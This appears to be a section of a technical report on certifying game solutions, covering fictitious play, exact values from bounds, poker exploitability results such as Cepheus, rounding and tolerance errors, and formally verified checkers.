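When a player has many optimal strategies, a solver can get closer and closer to the set of them without approaching any one strategy in it. By Moon's theorem, fictitious play always does this when the optimal strategies fill a whole region, each use every action, and the player starts outside the region. The theorem also assumes that neither player has a strictly dominated action, meaning one that some other strategy always beats. This loses little generality because fictitious play eventually stops playing such actions.

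In the earlier example with rows (1, 0, 1/4) and (0, 1, 1/4), any probability of row 1 from 1/4 to 3/4 is optimal, and the frequencies keep moving within and beyond this range. If both players start with their first action and break ties in its favour, player 1's frequency of row 1 is 3/5 after five rounds, 1/4 after 12 and 3/4 after 48. While the frequency is inside the range, player 2's best reply is column 3, which pays 1/4 whichever row player 1 chooses. The row with the higher total payoff against player 2's past play therefore stays ahead, and player 1 repeats it until the frequency leaves the range on the other side.

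The gap still closes, falling from 0.23 after 12 rounds to 0.07 after 48. At both times player 1's frequencies are exactly optimal, so the whole gap comes from player 2. A solver that stops when the gap is small enough can correctly accept either of player 1's strategies. But these strategies, 1/4 and 3/4, are as far apart as two optimal strategies in this game can be, and which one the solver returns depends only on when it stops.

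### When the bounds fix the exact value

A rough certificate can sometimes prove the exact value. In chess or checkers, the players take turns, see the whole board and face no chance events, so the value must be a win, a draw or a loss, scored as 1, 0 or −1. If L = −0.9 and U = 0.9, the value cannot be −1 or 1, so the game is a draw. This solves the game ultra-weakly, even though the gap is 1.8 and player 1's strategy may lose 90% of its games against a perfect opponent.

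With simultaneous moves or hidden information, the value can lie between the outcomes, as it does at 1/2 in the penny game. But in a matrix game with whole-number payoffs, the value is always a fraction whose denominator is at most some limit D. Two different fractions a/b and c/d differ by |ad − bc|/(bd). The numerator is a nonzero whole number, so the difference is at least 1/(bd), which is at least 1/D². An interval shorter than 1/D² therefore contains at most one possible value.

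For the running example, D = 8. The value of a two-by-two game is either one of its entries or the result of this formula, which multiplies along the diagonals:

(3 × 2 − (−1) × (−2)) / (3 + 2 + 1 + 2) = 4/8.

If all we have is a limit of 8 on the value's denominator, we need an interval shorter than 1/64, or 0.0156. Suppose a solver finds the mixes (0.501, 0.499) and (0.376, 0.624). The first guarantees 2 − 3 × 0.501 = 0.497, and the second concedes at most 4 × 0.376 − 1 = 0.504. The only fraction between these bounds with a denominator of 8 or less is 1/2, so the value must be 1/2. The earlier bounds of 0.35 and 0.60 were too wide, since 3/8, 2/5, 3/7, 4/7 and 3/5 also fit.

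D grows quickly with the size of the matrix. If each player has n actions and every payoff is −1, 0 or 1, a standard bound on determinants gives D = (n + 1)^((n+1)/2). For ten actions, D is about 534,000, so the gap has to be below 3.5 × 10^−12. For a hundred actions, the gap has to be below about 4 × 10^−203. Actual denominators are often much smaller, but using a smaller D requires a justification for that game.

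### From approximate strategies to exact ones

Knowing that the value is 1/2 does not by itself turn (0.501, 0.499) into an optimal mix. A solver can often get there by using the approximate strategies to guess which actions matter:

1. List the actions that each player uses with more than negligible probability.
2. Find the mix of player 1's listed rows that earns the same against all of player 2's listed columns, and the mix of those columns that concedes the same to all the listed rows.
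3. Compute L and U for the new pair in exact fractions, over every action in the game. If they are equal, both strategies are optimal.

In the running example, both players use both actions. Setting 5p − 2 equal to 2 − 3p gives p = 1/2, and setting 4q − 1 equal to 2 − 4q gives q = 3/8. Both L and U are then exactly 1/2.

Step 3 detects any wrong guess made in step 1. In the δ example, a solver that had stopped at row 2 and column 1 would list only those two actions. The check would give L = −δ and U = 0, and the best response to column 1 would be the missing row 1. Adding row 1 and solving again gives row 1 against column 1, with a gap of zero.

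Equations alone may not be enough when there are several optimal strategies. After 48 rounds of fictitious play on the game with rows (1, 0, 1/4) and (0, 1, 1/4), player 2 has used all three columns. For all three to earn the same, p and 1 − p would both have to equal 1/4, which is impossible. If the solver drops the two columns that player 2 uses less than 15% of the time, the equations no longer restrict p at all. It must then add the inequalities p ≥ 1/4 and 1 − p ≥ 1/4, and any solution of these passes the check. Linear programming handles equations and inequalities together. The certificates for Leduc poker described earlier already have a gap of zero, so they need no repair.

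With the exact value v, the solver can also describe every optimal strategy. Player 1's optimal strategies are the mixes that earn at least v against each column, which gives one inequality per column. If L replaces v, the inequalities still allow every optimal strategy but may allow many others. In the δ example with L = −δ, they allow every mix of the two rows.

### Games without an exact answer of this kind

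In games that move between states, the value can be irrational even when every payoff and probability is a simple fraction. In one variant of the penny game, a correct guess of heads wins 1 at once, while after a correct guess of tails a fair coin decides whether player 1 wins 1 or the players start again. A wrong guess ends the game with no payment. If z is the value, the matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, (1 + z)/2), and its value is (1 + z)/(3 + z). Setting this equal to z gives z² + 2z − 1 = 0, so z = √2 − 1, or about 0.4142.

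After four rounds of value iteration from both sides, the bounds on this game's value are 12/29 and 17/41, only 0.0008 apart. A program that looked for the simplest fraction in that interval would return 12/29, but the value is irrational, so no fraction is correct, however narrow the interval. To state the value exactly, a program can give the equation that the value satisfies, together with an interval that contains just one of the equation's solutions.

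Other games have a simple value but no optimal strategy for one player. Everett's penny game has a value of 1, and player 1 can guarantee any amount below 1 but not 1 itself. The game is therefore ultra-weakly solved but cannot be weakly solved, and no pair of strategies has a gap of zero. Only player 1 lacks an optimal strategy, because the player who tries to prevent the goal in a reachability game always has one, as Grobelna and colleagues note.

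### What the limit hold'em computation proved

Large poker games are too big to solve exactly. The largest well-known certificate is for two-player limit Texas hold'em. Bowling and colleagues ran 1,579 rounds of CFR+ on 200 machines for 68.5 days and reached an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. They measured the strategies from the last round because the average strategies turned out to be more exploitable. The regret argument gives a guarantee only for the average strategies, but the measured gap is valid without it.

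The dealer acts from a better position, so the two seats have different values. From the exploitability in each seat, Bowling and colleagues calculated that the dealer's value lies between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The exploitability of 0.986 is the average over the two seats, so the gap is twice that, about 1.97, which matches the interval's width after rounding. The lower bound is far above zero, which proves that the dealer has an advantage, as players had long believed. The bounds don't give the exact value, so by the strict definitions the game is not even ultra-weakly solved.

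The phrase "essentially weakly solved" also rests on a statistical argument. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. Over a lifetime of 61 million hands, a perfect opponent would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds from the strategy, with a standard deviation of about 39,000, and would finish behind in roughly one lifetime in 16. Bowling and colleagues set their threshold at 1.64 × 5/√n big blinds per hand for n hands, which is 0.00105 for one lifetime. A hundred lifetimes of play would lower the threshold to about 0.0001, and the strategy would fail the test even though the bounds on the dealer's value would be the same.

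The certificate also does not show how other optimal strategies play. The certified strategy calls as the dealer's first action only 0.06% of the time, which agrees with conventional advice to raise or fold, but Bowling and colleagues caution that different equilibria may play differently.

In a longer 2017 version of the paper, Bowling and colleagues compared older poker programs with the new one, Cepheus, reporting the results in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

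| Program | Exploitability | Loss against Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.7 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

Polaris 2008 narrowly beat professional players, but a best response would have won ten times as much from it as Cepheus did. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than Polaris against Cepheus, although it was almost twice as exploitable. A close match with a nearly optimal opponent is therefore weak evidence that a strategy is nearly optimal. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against an optimal opponent, because that opponent doesn't try to exploit the pattern.

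### Poker since then

No-limit hold'em is far larger than limit hold'em because players choose the size of their bets. Computers have become much better than people at it, but the evidence comes mostly from matches. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in its review of earlier work, credits CFR+ with solving limit hold'em and lists the no-limit programs Libratus and DeepStack for defeating professionals.

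A more recent program, GTO Wizard AI, computes its strategy during play instead of storing one in advance. It beat Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 big blinds per hundred hands over 150,000 hands. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) describe its exploitability as close to zero. That may be right, but beating Slumbot does not put a limit on what a best response could win against GTO Wizard AI. In limit hold'em, researchers could not measure how exploitable their programs were until 2011, when a faster method of computing best responses made it possible.

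Provost and colleagues use the program as a standard opponent for testing others. The test detects actions that lose money against an equilibrium strategy, but they note that it doesn't detect a player who chooses reasonable actions with the wrong frequencies, because the program doesn't adapt to its opponents.

### Poor play in positions that rarely or never arise

L and U bound the game's value from the opening position, so a small gap between them doesn't rule out very bad moves in other positions. Suppose player 1 can end the game at once for a payoff of 0.5, or continue to a position where they choose between 0.4 and −100. A strategy that ends the game at once but would choose −100 in the later position is exactly optimal, because it guarantees 0.5. The bad choice matters only if player 1 continues by mistake or play starts from the later position.

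The certified strategy can also fail to exploit an opponent's mistakes. Suppose player 2 can end the game for a payoff of 0, or blunder into a position where player 1 can take 10 or 1. The value is 0, and a strategy that takes 1 still guarantees 0, so its certificate has a gap of zero even though it gets 9 less than it could whenever player 2 blunders. This is acceptable in a weak solution, which only has to achieve the value from the opening, but not in a strong one.

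A strategy with a small gap can still contain large errors in positions that chance makes rare. A pair of aces comes up once in 221 hands of Texas hold'em. A dealer who lost 0.4 big blinds more than necessary on every pair of aces would lose only an extra 0.0018 big blinds per hand on average, which is less than the gap of 0.00197 in the limit hold'em certificate. The certificate therefore cannot rule out an error of this size with one particular pair, though it rules out making such errors with many hands at once.

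The choice of solver matters here, even if the certificate is the same. Counterfactual regret minimisation keeps updating a player's strategy at positions that the strategy itself avoids, so its play there may still be sensible. Certificates built by exploring only part of a game may not specify any play at those positions.

One remedy is to require every action to have at least a small probability. If player 1 has to continue with probability 0.01 in the first example, choosing −100 instead of 0.4 loses about 1 on average, which shows up in the gap. This increases the loss from errors in neglected positions but slightly changes the game. Another remedy is to measure the gap from each position that matters, but some games with hidden states have no policy that is optimal from every starting position, as the last section showed.

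### General payoffs

In a zero-sum game, a pair with a small gap has a payoff close to the value even if its strategies are far from optimal. With general payoffs, the payoffs can be far off as well. Suppose two players each choose to cooperate or defect:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 1, 1 | 0, 1.01 |
| Player 1 defects | 1.01, 0 | 0.01, 0.01 |

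Defecting earns each player 0.01 more than cooperating, whatever the other does, so the only exact equilibrium is mutual defection, in which each player earns 0.01. Mutual cooperation, in which each player earns 1, is a 0.01-equilibrium because neither player can gain more than 0.01 by switching.

A smaller ε helps only gradually, because a player who cooperates with probability c can gain only 0.01c by switching. At ε = 0.005, both players can still cooperate half the time and earn 0.505 each. At ε = 0.0001, they can cooperate at most 1% of the time, and neither can earn more than 0.02. With three or more players, ε may have to be extremely small to guarantee that an ε-equilibrium is near an exact one. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) constructs three-player games in which an ε-equilibrium is far from every exact equilibrium even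 though ε is about 2^(−2^(cn)), where n measures the size of the game and c is a constant. If c were 1, a game of size 10 would have ε near 10^−308.

Such tiny numbers arise because, with three players, one player's payoff can depend on the product of the other two players' probabilities. A game can therefore force one probability to be the square of another. Squaring 1/2 repeatedly gives 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and, after n steps, 2^(−2^n). Another player's best action can depend on whether that last probability is zero or tiny. A player who treats it as zero loses almost no payoff, so both conditions for an ε-equilibrium still hold, but the player chooses a completely different action.

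With two players, each payoff is linear in the opponent's probabilities, and the smallest numbers that matter need only a reasonable number of digits. A solver with enough precision can then guess which actions the equilibrium uses and check the guess exactly. Etessami and Yannakakis show that with three players, getting close to an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots. That problem is not even known to be in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

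## What else has to be right for a certificate to hold?

The proof that a small gap gives an ε-equilibrium assumes that L and U are computed exactly and for the original game. But computers round numbers, and solvers often work on a simplified version of the game. Either can make a solver report a wrong result, even if its stopping rule is sound.

### Rounding errors

Most solvers use double precision, a number format that keeps about 16 significant digits. Each addition or multiplication has a relative error of at most 1.1 × 10^−16. In a matrix game with 1,000 actions per player and payoffs between −1 and 1, the total error in a best-response payoff is at most about 10^−13, which is negligible for a gap of 0.01. But an error that size would make it impossible to prove a gap of 4 × 10^−203, which a solver may need to identify the exact value of a 100-action game.

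Rounded probabilities can cause larger errors. In rock-paper-scissors with 1 added to every payoff, a loss pays 0, a tie 1 and a win 2. The value is 1, and player 2's optimal strategy plays each action with probability 1/3. If a program stores each probability as 0.33, every row appears to earn 0.99, and the program reports U = 0.99, below the true value. The stored probabilities add up to 0.99, so they are not a strategy. Storing 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34 instead gives a strategy and a valid bound, U = 1.01.

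Rounding in a chosen direction keeps the bounds valid. Processors can round every result down, or every result up, instead of to the nearest number. If a program rounds down throughout the calculation of L and up throughout the calculation of U, rounding never makes L too high or U too low. The program should also round up when it subtracts L from U, so that it does not stop too early.

Multiplying two negative lower bounds may not give a lower bound on the product. For example, −2 is a lower bound on 1, but (−2) × (−2) = 4 is not a lower bound on 1 × 1. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* avoids this problem by allowing only non-negative numbers. In a matrix game, a program can make every payoff non-negative by adding a large enough constant to each, which raises the game's value by the same constant.

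Rounding errors can build up when a solver updates its bounds many times, as in games that move between states. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Hartmanns, 2021) gives a one-player example in which the probability of reaching the goal is 1/2 + 10^−18. Double precision rounds this to exactly 1/2. The widely used tools PRISM, Storm and mcsta could wrongly report that the probability was at most 1/2, even when the user asked for a method that is sound in exact arithmetic.

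After Hartmanns added directed rounding to mcsta, it returned "unknown" for this question. Directed rounding keeps the bounds on the correct sides of the true value, but they may stop moving before the gap reaches ε. The program therefore also stops when no bound changes, and returns the wider interval. Ordinary rounding can also stall, without any warning. In a 2020 competition, mcsta ran ordinary value iteration until the numbers stopped changing, and in 9 of the 44 problems it attempted, the answer was still off by more than the permitted error.

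Directed rounding adds almost no running time on processors whose instructions include the rounding direction, but on others it can at least double the running time. If a program does the same calculation twice, rounding down and then up, the compiler may undo the directed rounding by doing the calculation once and reusing the result. Hartmanns inspected the machine code to check that this had not happened.

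### Tolerances in linear programming

Linear-programming software usually accepts solutions that violate the constraints slightly, within a tolerance such as 10^−6. In the running example, the linear program maximizes the guarantee z over the probability p of row 1. With that tolerance, the software could return p = 1/2 and z = 0.500001. If a solver reported z as L, the lower bound would exceed the game's value of 1/2.

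In a matrix game, the solver can easily fix this by discarding z and computing L directly from p, since any non-negative probabilities that add up to 1 form a valid strategy. The corrected L is 1/2.

*Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (Casablanca, Sidaway and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for general linear programs that works in floating point, raises the precision when necessary and checks its results in exact fractions. It keeps two solutions, one bounding the optimum from above and the other from below, and stops when the bounds are within a chosen δ of each other. For a matrix game, the solutions are the two players' strategies, so the certificate is the same as the one in this report.

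*Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024) checked the decisions of SCIP, an optimisation program, in exact arithmetic and found that the overwhelming majority were correct, even on numerically difficult problems. The main exception was subproblems with no exact solution, where SCIP sometimes accepted a solution that slightly broke the constraints. Tightening the tolerance for such violations only partly fixed this. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes a new SCIP mode that uses no tolerances and can write out a proof of its bounds for separate programs to check.

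### Verified solvers and separate checkers

A user who doesn't want to trust a solver can rely on a proof that the program is correct, or check each answer separately. Interval iteration, which updates both bounds at once, has a verified version with an Isabelle proof that covers the algorithm, the rounding and the low-level code. This version runs about as fast as unverified programs. The proof guarantees that the true probability lies between the two reported bounds. It does not guarantee that the bounds will get within ε of each other, but a user can see whether they have.

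The same paper lists errors in earlier work that was supposed to be sound. The published pseudocode for sound value iteration, the 2018 method, has a small omission that affects only 1 of 78 models in a standard test set. Mcsta's interval iteration for expected rewards fails to converge on some inputs. These errors are separate from the flawed stopping criteria described earlier, where the theory was wrong.

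*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach. Its certificate gives a lower and an upper bound for every state, and the checker applies one more update to them in exact fractions. If the update raises no upper bound, the upper bounds are valid. A lower bound needs more evidence because a player may be able to stay in the same state forever while L remains at 0.5, as in the earlier example.

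The certificate therefore also gives each state a whole number, with 0 for the goal. To certify what a fixed strategy guarantees against any opponent, the checker confirms that the lower bounds meet two conditions.

1. One more update does not lower any of them.
2. From every state with a positive lower bound, whatever the opponent does, some possible next state has a smaller number.

"Stay" fails the second test because its only next state is the current one. "Go" passes because it can reach the goal directly, so its state can have the number 1.

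A formally verified checker accepts or rejects these certificates. In the tests, ordinary floating-point interval iteration produced many invalid certificates. Directed rounding helped, as did moving each new bound slightly back towards the old one. An exact method and the best floating-point variant together certified about 90% of the test problems. The checker usually took less than 30 seconds for problems with up to a million states. It also exposed bugs in the code that produced the certificates.

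All these tools for problems with states cover only one-player decision problems. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024), in which a verified checker accepts or rejects the answers of an unverified linear-programming solver, has the same limit. These tools are still useful for games, because fixing one player's strategy leaves the opponent with a one-player problem. Two one-player certificates are therefore enough to certify a gap, if the strategies are simple enough to write into the problem.

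*The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) uses this idea for games in which both players move at once. Its certificate contains both strategies and, for each strategy, bounds on the opponent's one-player problem. Payoffs are discounted, so one more update is enough to check both kinds of bound. Suppose player 1 always plays (1/2, 1/2) in the running example, with γ = 0.9. The update turns z into 0.5 + 0.9z. It raises a claimed lower bound of 4.9 to 4.91, so that bound is valid. It lowers a claimed lower bound of 5.1 to 5.09, so the checker rejects that bound, which is above the true value of 5.

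To approximate a game without discounting, Asadi and Chatterjee need a discount factor such as 1 − 2^(−1024), which double precision would round to 1. They store such numbers as sums of powers of two. For example, 1/2 − 2^(−1,048,576) has more than a million binary digits, but they can store it as two signs and two exponents. They prove that a certificate of manageable size always exists and that a program can check it in polynomial time using exact arithmetic. Finding one may still be very slow. The certificate bounds the value of the original game, but it certifies the two strategies only for the discounted version.

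*Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) also covers two-player games. Its certificates give an upper limit on the probability that play ever leaves a chosen set of safe states, whatever player 2 does. They can represent randomised strategies as well as fixed choices. Each certificate proves only one player's guarantee, and a gap requires a guarantee for each player.

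Machine-checked equilibria already exist for matrix games. In *From Rules to Nash Equilibria*, Ramos and Soria (2026) study the choice of deck for a Pokémon card tournament as a game with 14 decks per player. A Python program proposes an equilibrium, and Lean checks in exact fractions that no deck does better against it. A bug in the Python program therefore cannot lead Lean to accept a false equilibrium. The check does rely on Lean's compiler, which is larger than the small core that normally checks Lean's proofs.

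*Linear Programming in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) presents a verified linear-programming solver built with zero-sum games in mind, and leaves a fully verified game solver as future work.

### Uncertain payoffs

Lean also doesn't check whether the payoffs are right. Ramos and Soria's payoffs are win rates from tournaments held in January and February 2026. When they varied the win rates 10,000 times within statistical error, the equilibrium used the same set of decks as the original in only 2.1% of the runs. The deck with the largest share in the original equilibrium (37.8%) had a share between 0 and 48.4% in the middle 95% of the runs.

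The gap is less sensitive to payoff errors than the strategies are. If every payoff in a zero-sum game is within d of its estimate, the gap grows by at most 2d, as it does with estimated chance events. A win rate based on about 100 matches is uncertain by about 9 percentage points. If the game is treated as zero-sum and no estimate is off by more than that, an equilibrium with a calculated gap of zero has a true gap of at most 18 points.

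### Certificates for a simplified game

Many poker programs solved a smaller game that grouped similar hands together, so a player had to treat every hand in a group the same way. An exact solution of the smaller game can be a poor strategy in the real one. Suppose player 2 sees a card that is equally likely to be red or black, then names a colour, winning 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. If the smaller game groups red and black together, player 2 can only guess, so the value is 0 and the gap between the bounds is zero. In the real game, player 2 always names the right colour, and the value to player 1 is −1.

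The faster best-response method of 2011 showed how much this mattered in limit hold'em. The ordinary calculation would have taken about ten years at three billion positions a second. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, reduced it to 76 days of work for one processor, or just over a day for 72 processors. Most of the saving came from three changes:

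- The program follows only what both players can see, such as bets and shared cards, and handles all of a player's possible hands together. It looks up the opponent's strategy once instead of up to 1,326 times.
- At the end of a hand, it sorts the possible hands by strength. It can then compare each hand with all the opponent's hands in a single pass, not one pair at a time.
- It treats deals that differ only by swapping suits as the same, which makes the tree about 21 times smaller.

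The table shows results for programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, with exploitability averaged over the two seats.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135.4 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141.4 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237.3 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300.0 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318.5 |
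| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399.4 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 421.9 |

Rockhopper was the competition's top-ranked program, but it was more than twice as exploitable as the least exploitable one. Even 135 is a lot, because professionals aim to win about 50 per hand, and a player who always folds loses 750. PULPO was the only program in the table that did not try to approximate an equilibrium.

Johanson and colleagues also found that solving the simplified game more accurately could make the strategy worse in the full game. As counterfactual regret minimisation ran, exploitability kept falling in the simplified game, but in the full game it fell quickly at first and then rose slowly. A solver that measured only the simplified game's gap would have kept running and shown steady progress. One strategy, solved with incorrect payoffs that gave the winner a 7% bonus, was slightly less exploitable in the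 real game than its counterpart solved with the correct payoffs (227 against 235).

In hold'em, larger and more detailed simplified games gave less exploitable strategies for every method tested. This need not happen in every game, because earlier work on toy poker games had found cases where a finer grouping gave a much more exploitable strategy.

Later theorems, including some for general game trees, limit how much a strategy can lose when the game is simplified. Zhang and Sandholm note that the methods behind these guarantees do not scale to games as large as no-limit hold'em. The methods also require knowing how the simplified game differs from the real one. Without such a theorem, a solver can still use any strategy from a simplified game, as long as it computes both best responses in the real game.

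### Checking the running example exactly

Anyone can check a matrix-game certificate using fractions. The earlier pair, written as x = (11/20, 9/20) and y = (2/5, 3/5), has non-negative probabilities that add up to 1. Strategy x earns 15/20 against column 1 and 7/20 against column 2, so L = 7/20. Against y, row 1 earns 3/5 and row 2 earns 2/5, so U = 3/5. The gap is exactly 3/5 − 7/20 = 1/4.

How the probabilities are written matters even here. Double precision cannot store 0.55 or 0.45 exactly, and the two stored numbers add up to 2^(−54) more than 1, so a strict checker would reject them. Publishing the fractions avoids this, as does publishing only 0.55 and letting the checker subtract it from 1.

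A published certificate should contain everything that such a check needs.

| What to publish | In the running example |
|---|---|
| The game | Rows (3, −1) and (−2, 2), paid by player 2 to player 1 |
| Both strategies | (11/20, 9/20) and (2/5, 3/5) |
| Both bounds | L = 7/20 and U = 3/5 |
| The gap convention | U − L = 1/4, the sum of the two players' possible gains |
| The arithmetic | Exact fractions |

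The bounds must apply to the original game, with its chance probabilities and any discount factor, as the Freeway result with γ = 0.999 showed. The convention for reporting exploitability also matters. For example, Hyperborean.IRO's 135.4 is an average over two seats, so its gap is about 271. If the bounds come from floating-point calculations, the certificate should include the rounding method the program used.

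In a game that moves between states, the checker needs bounds for every state. If the game has no discounting, the checker also needs the whole numbers that prove progress towards the goal. If the solver explored only part of a game tree, the certificate must include the payoff range at each unexplored position and the reason the range is correct, and the certificate's gap must include any solver error. If the solver estimated chance events from samples, the certificate should also state the probability that the bounds are wrong.
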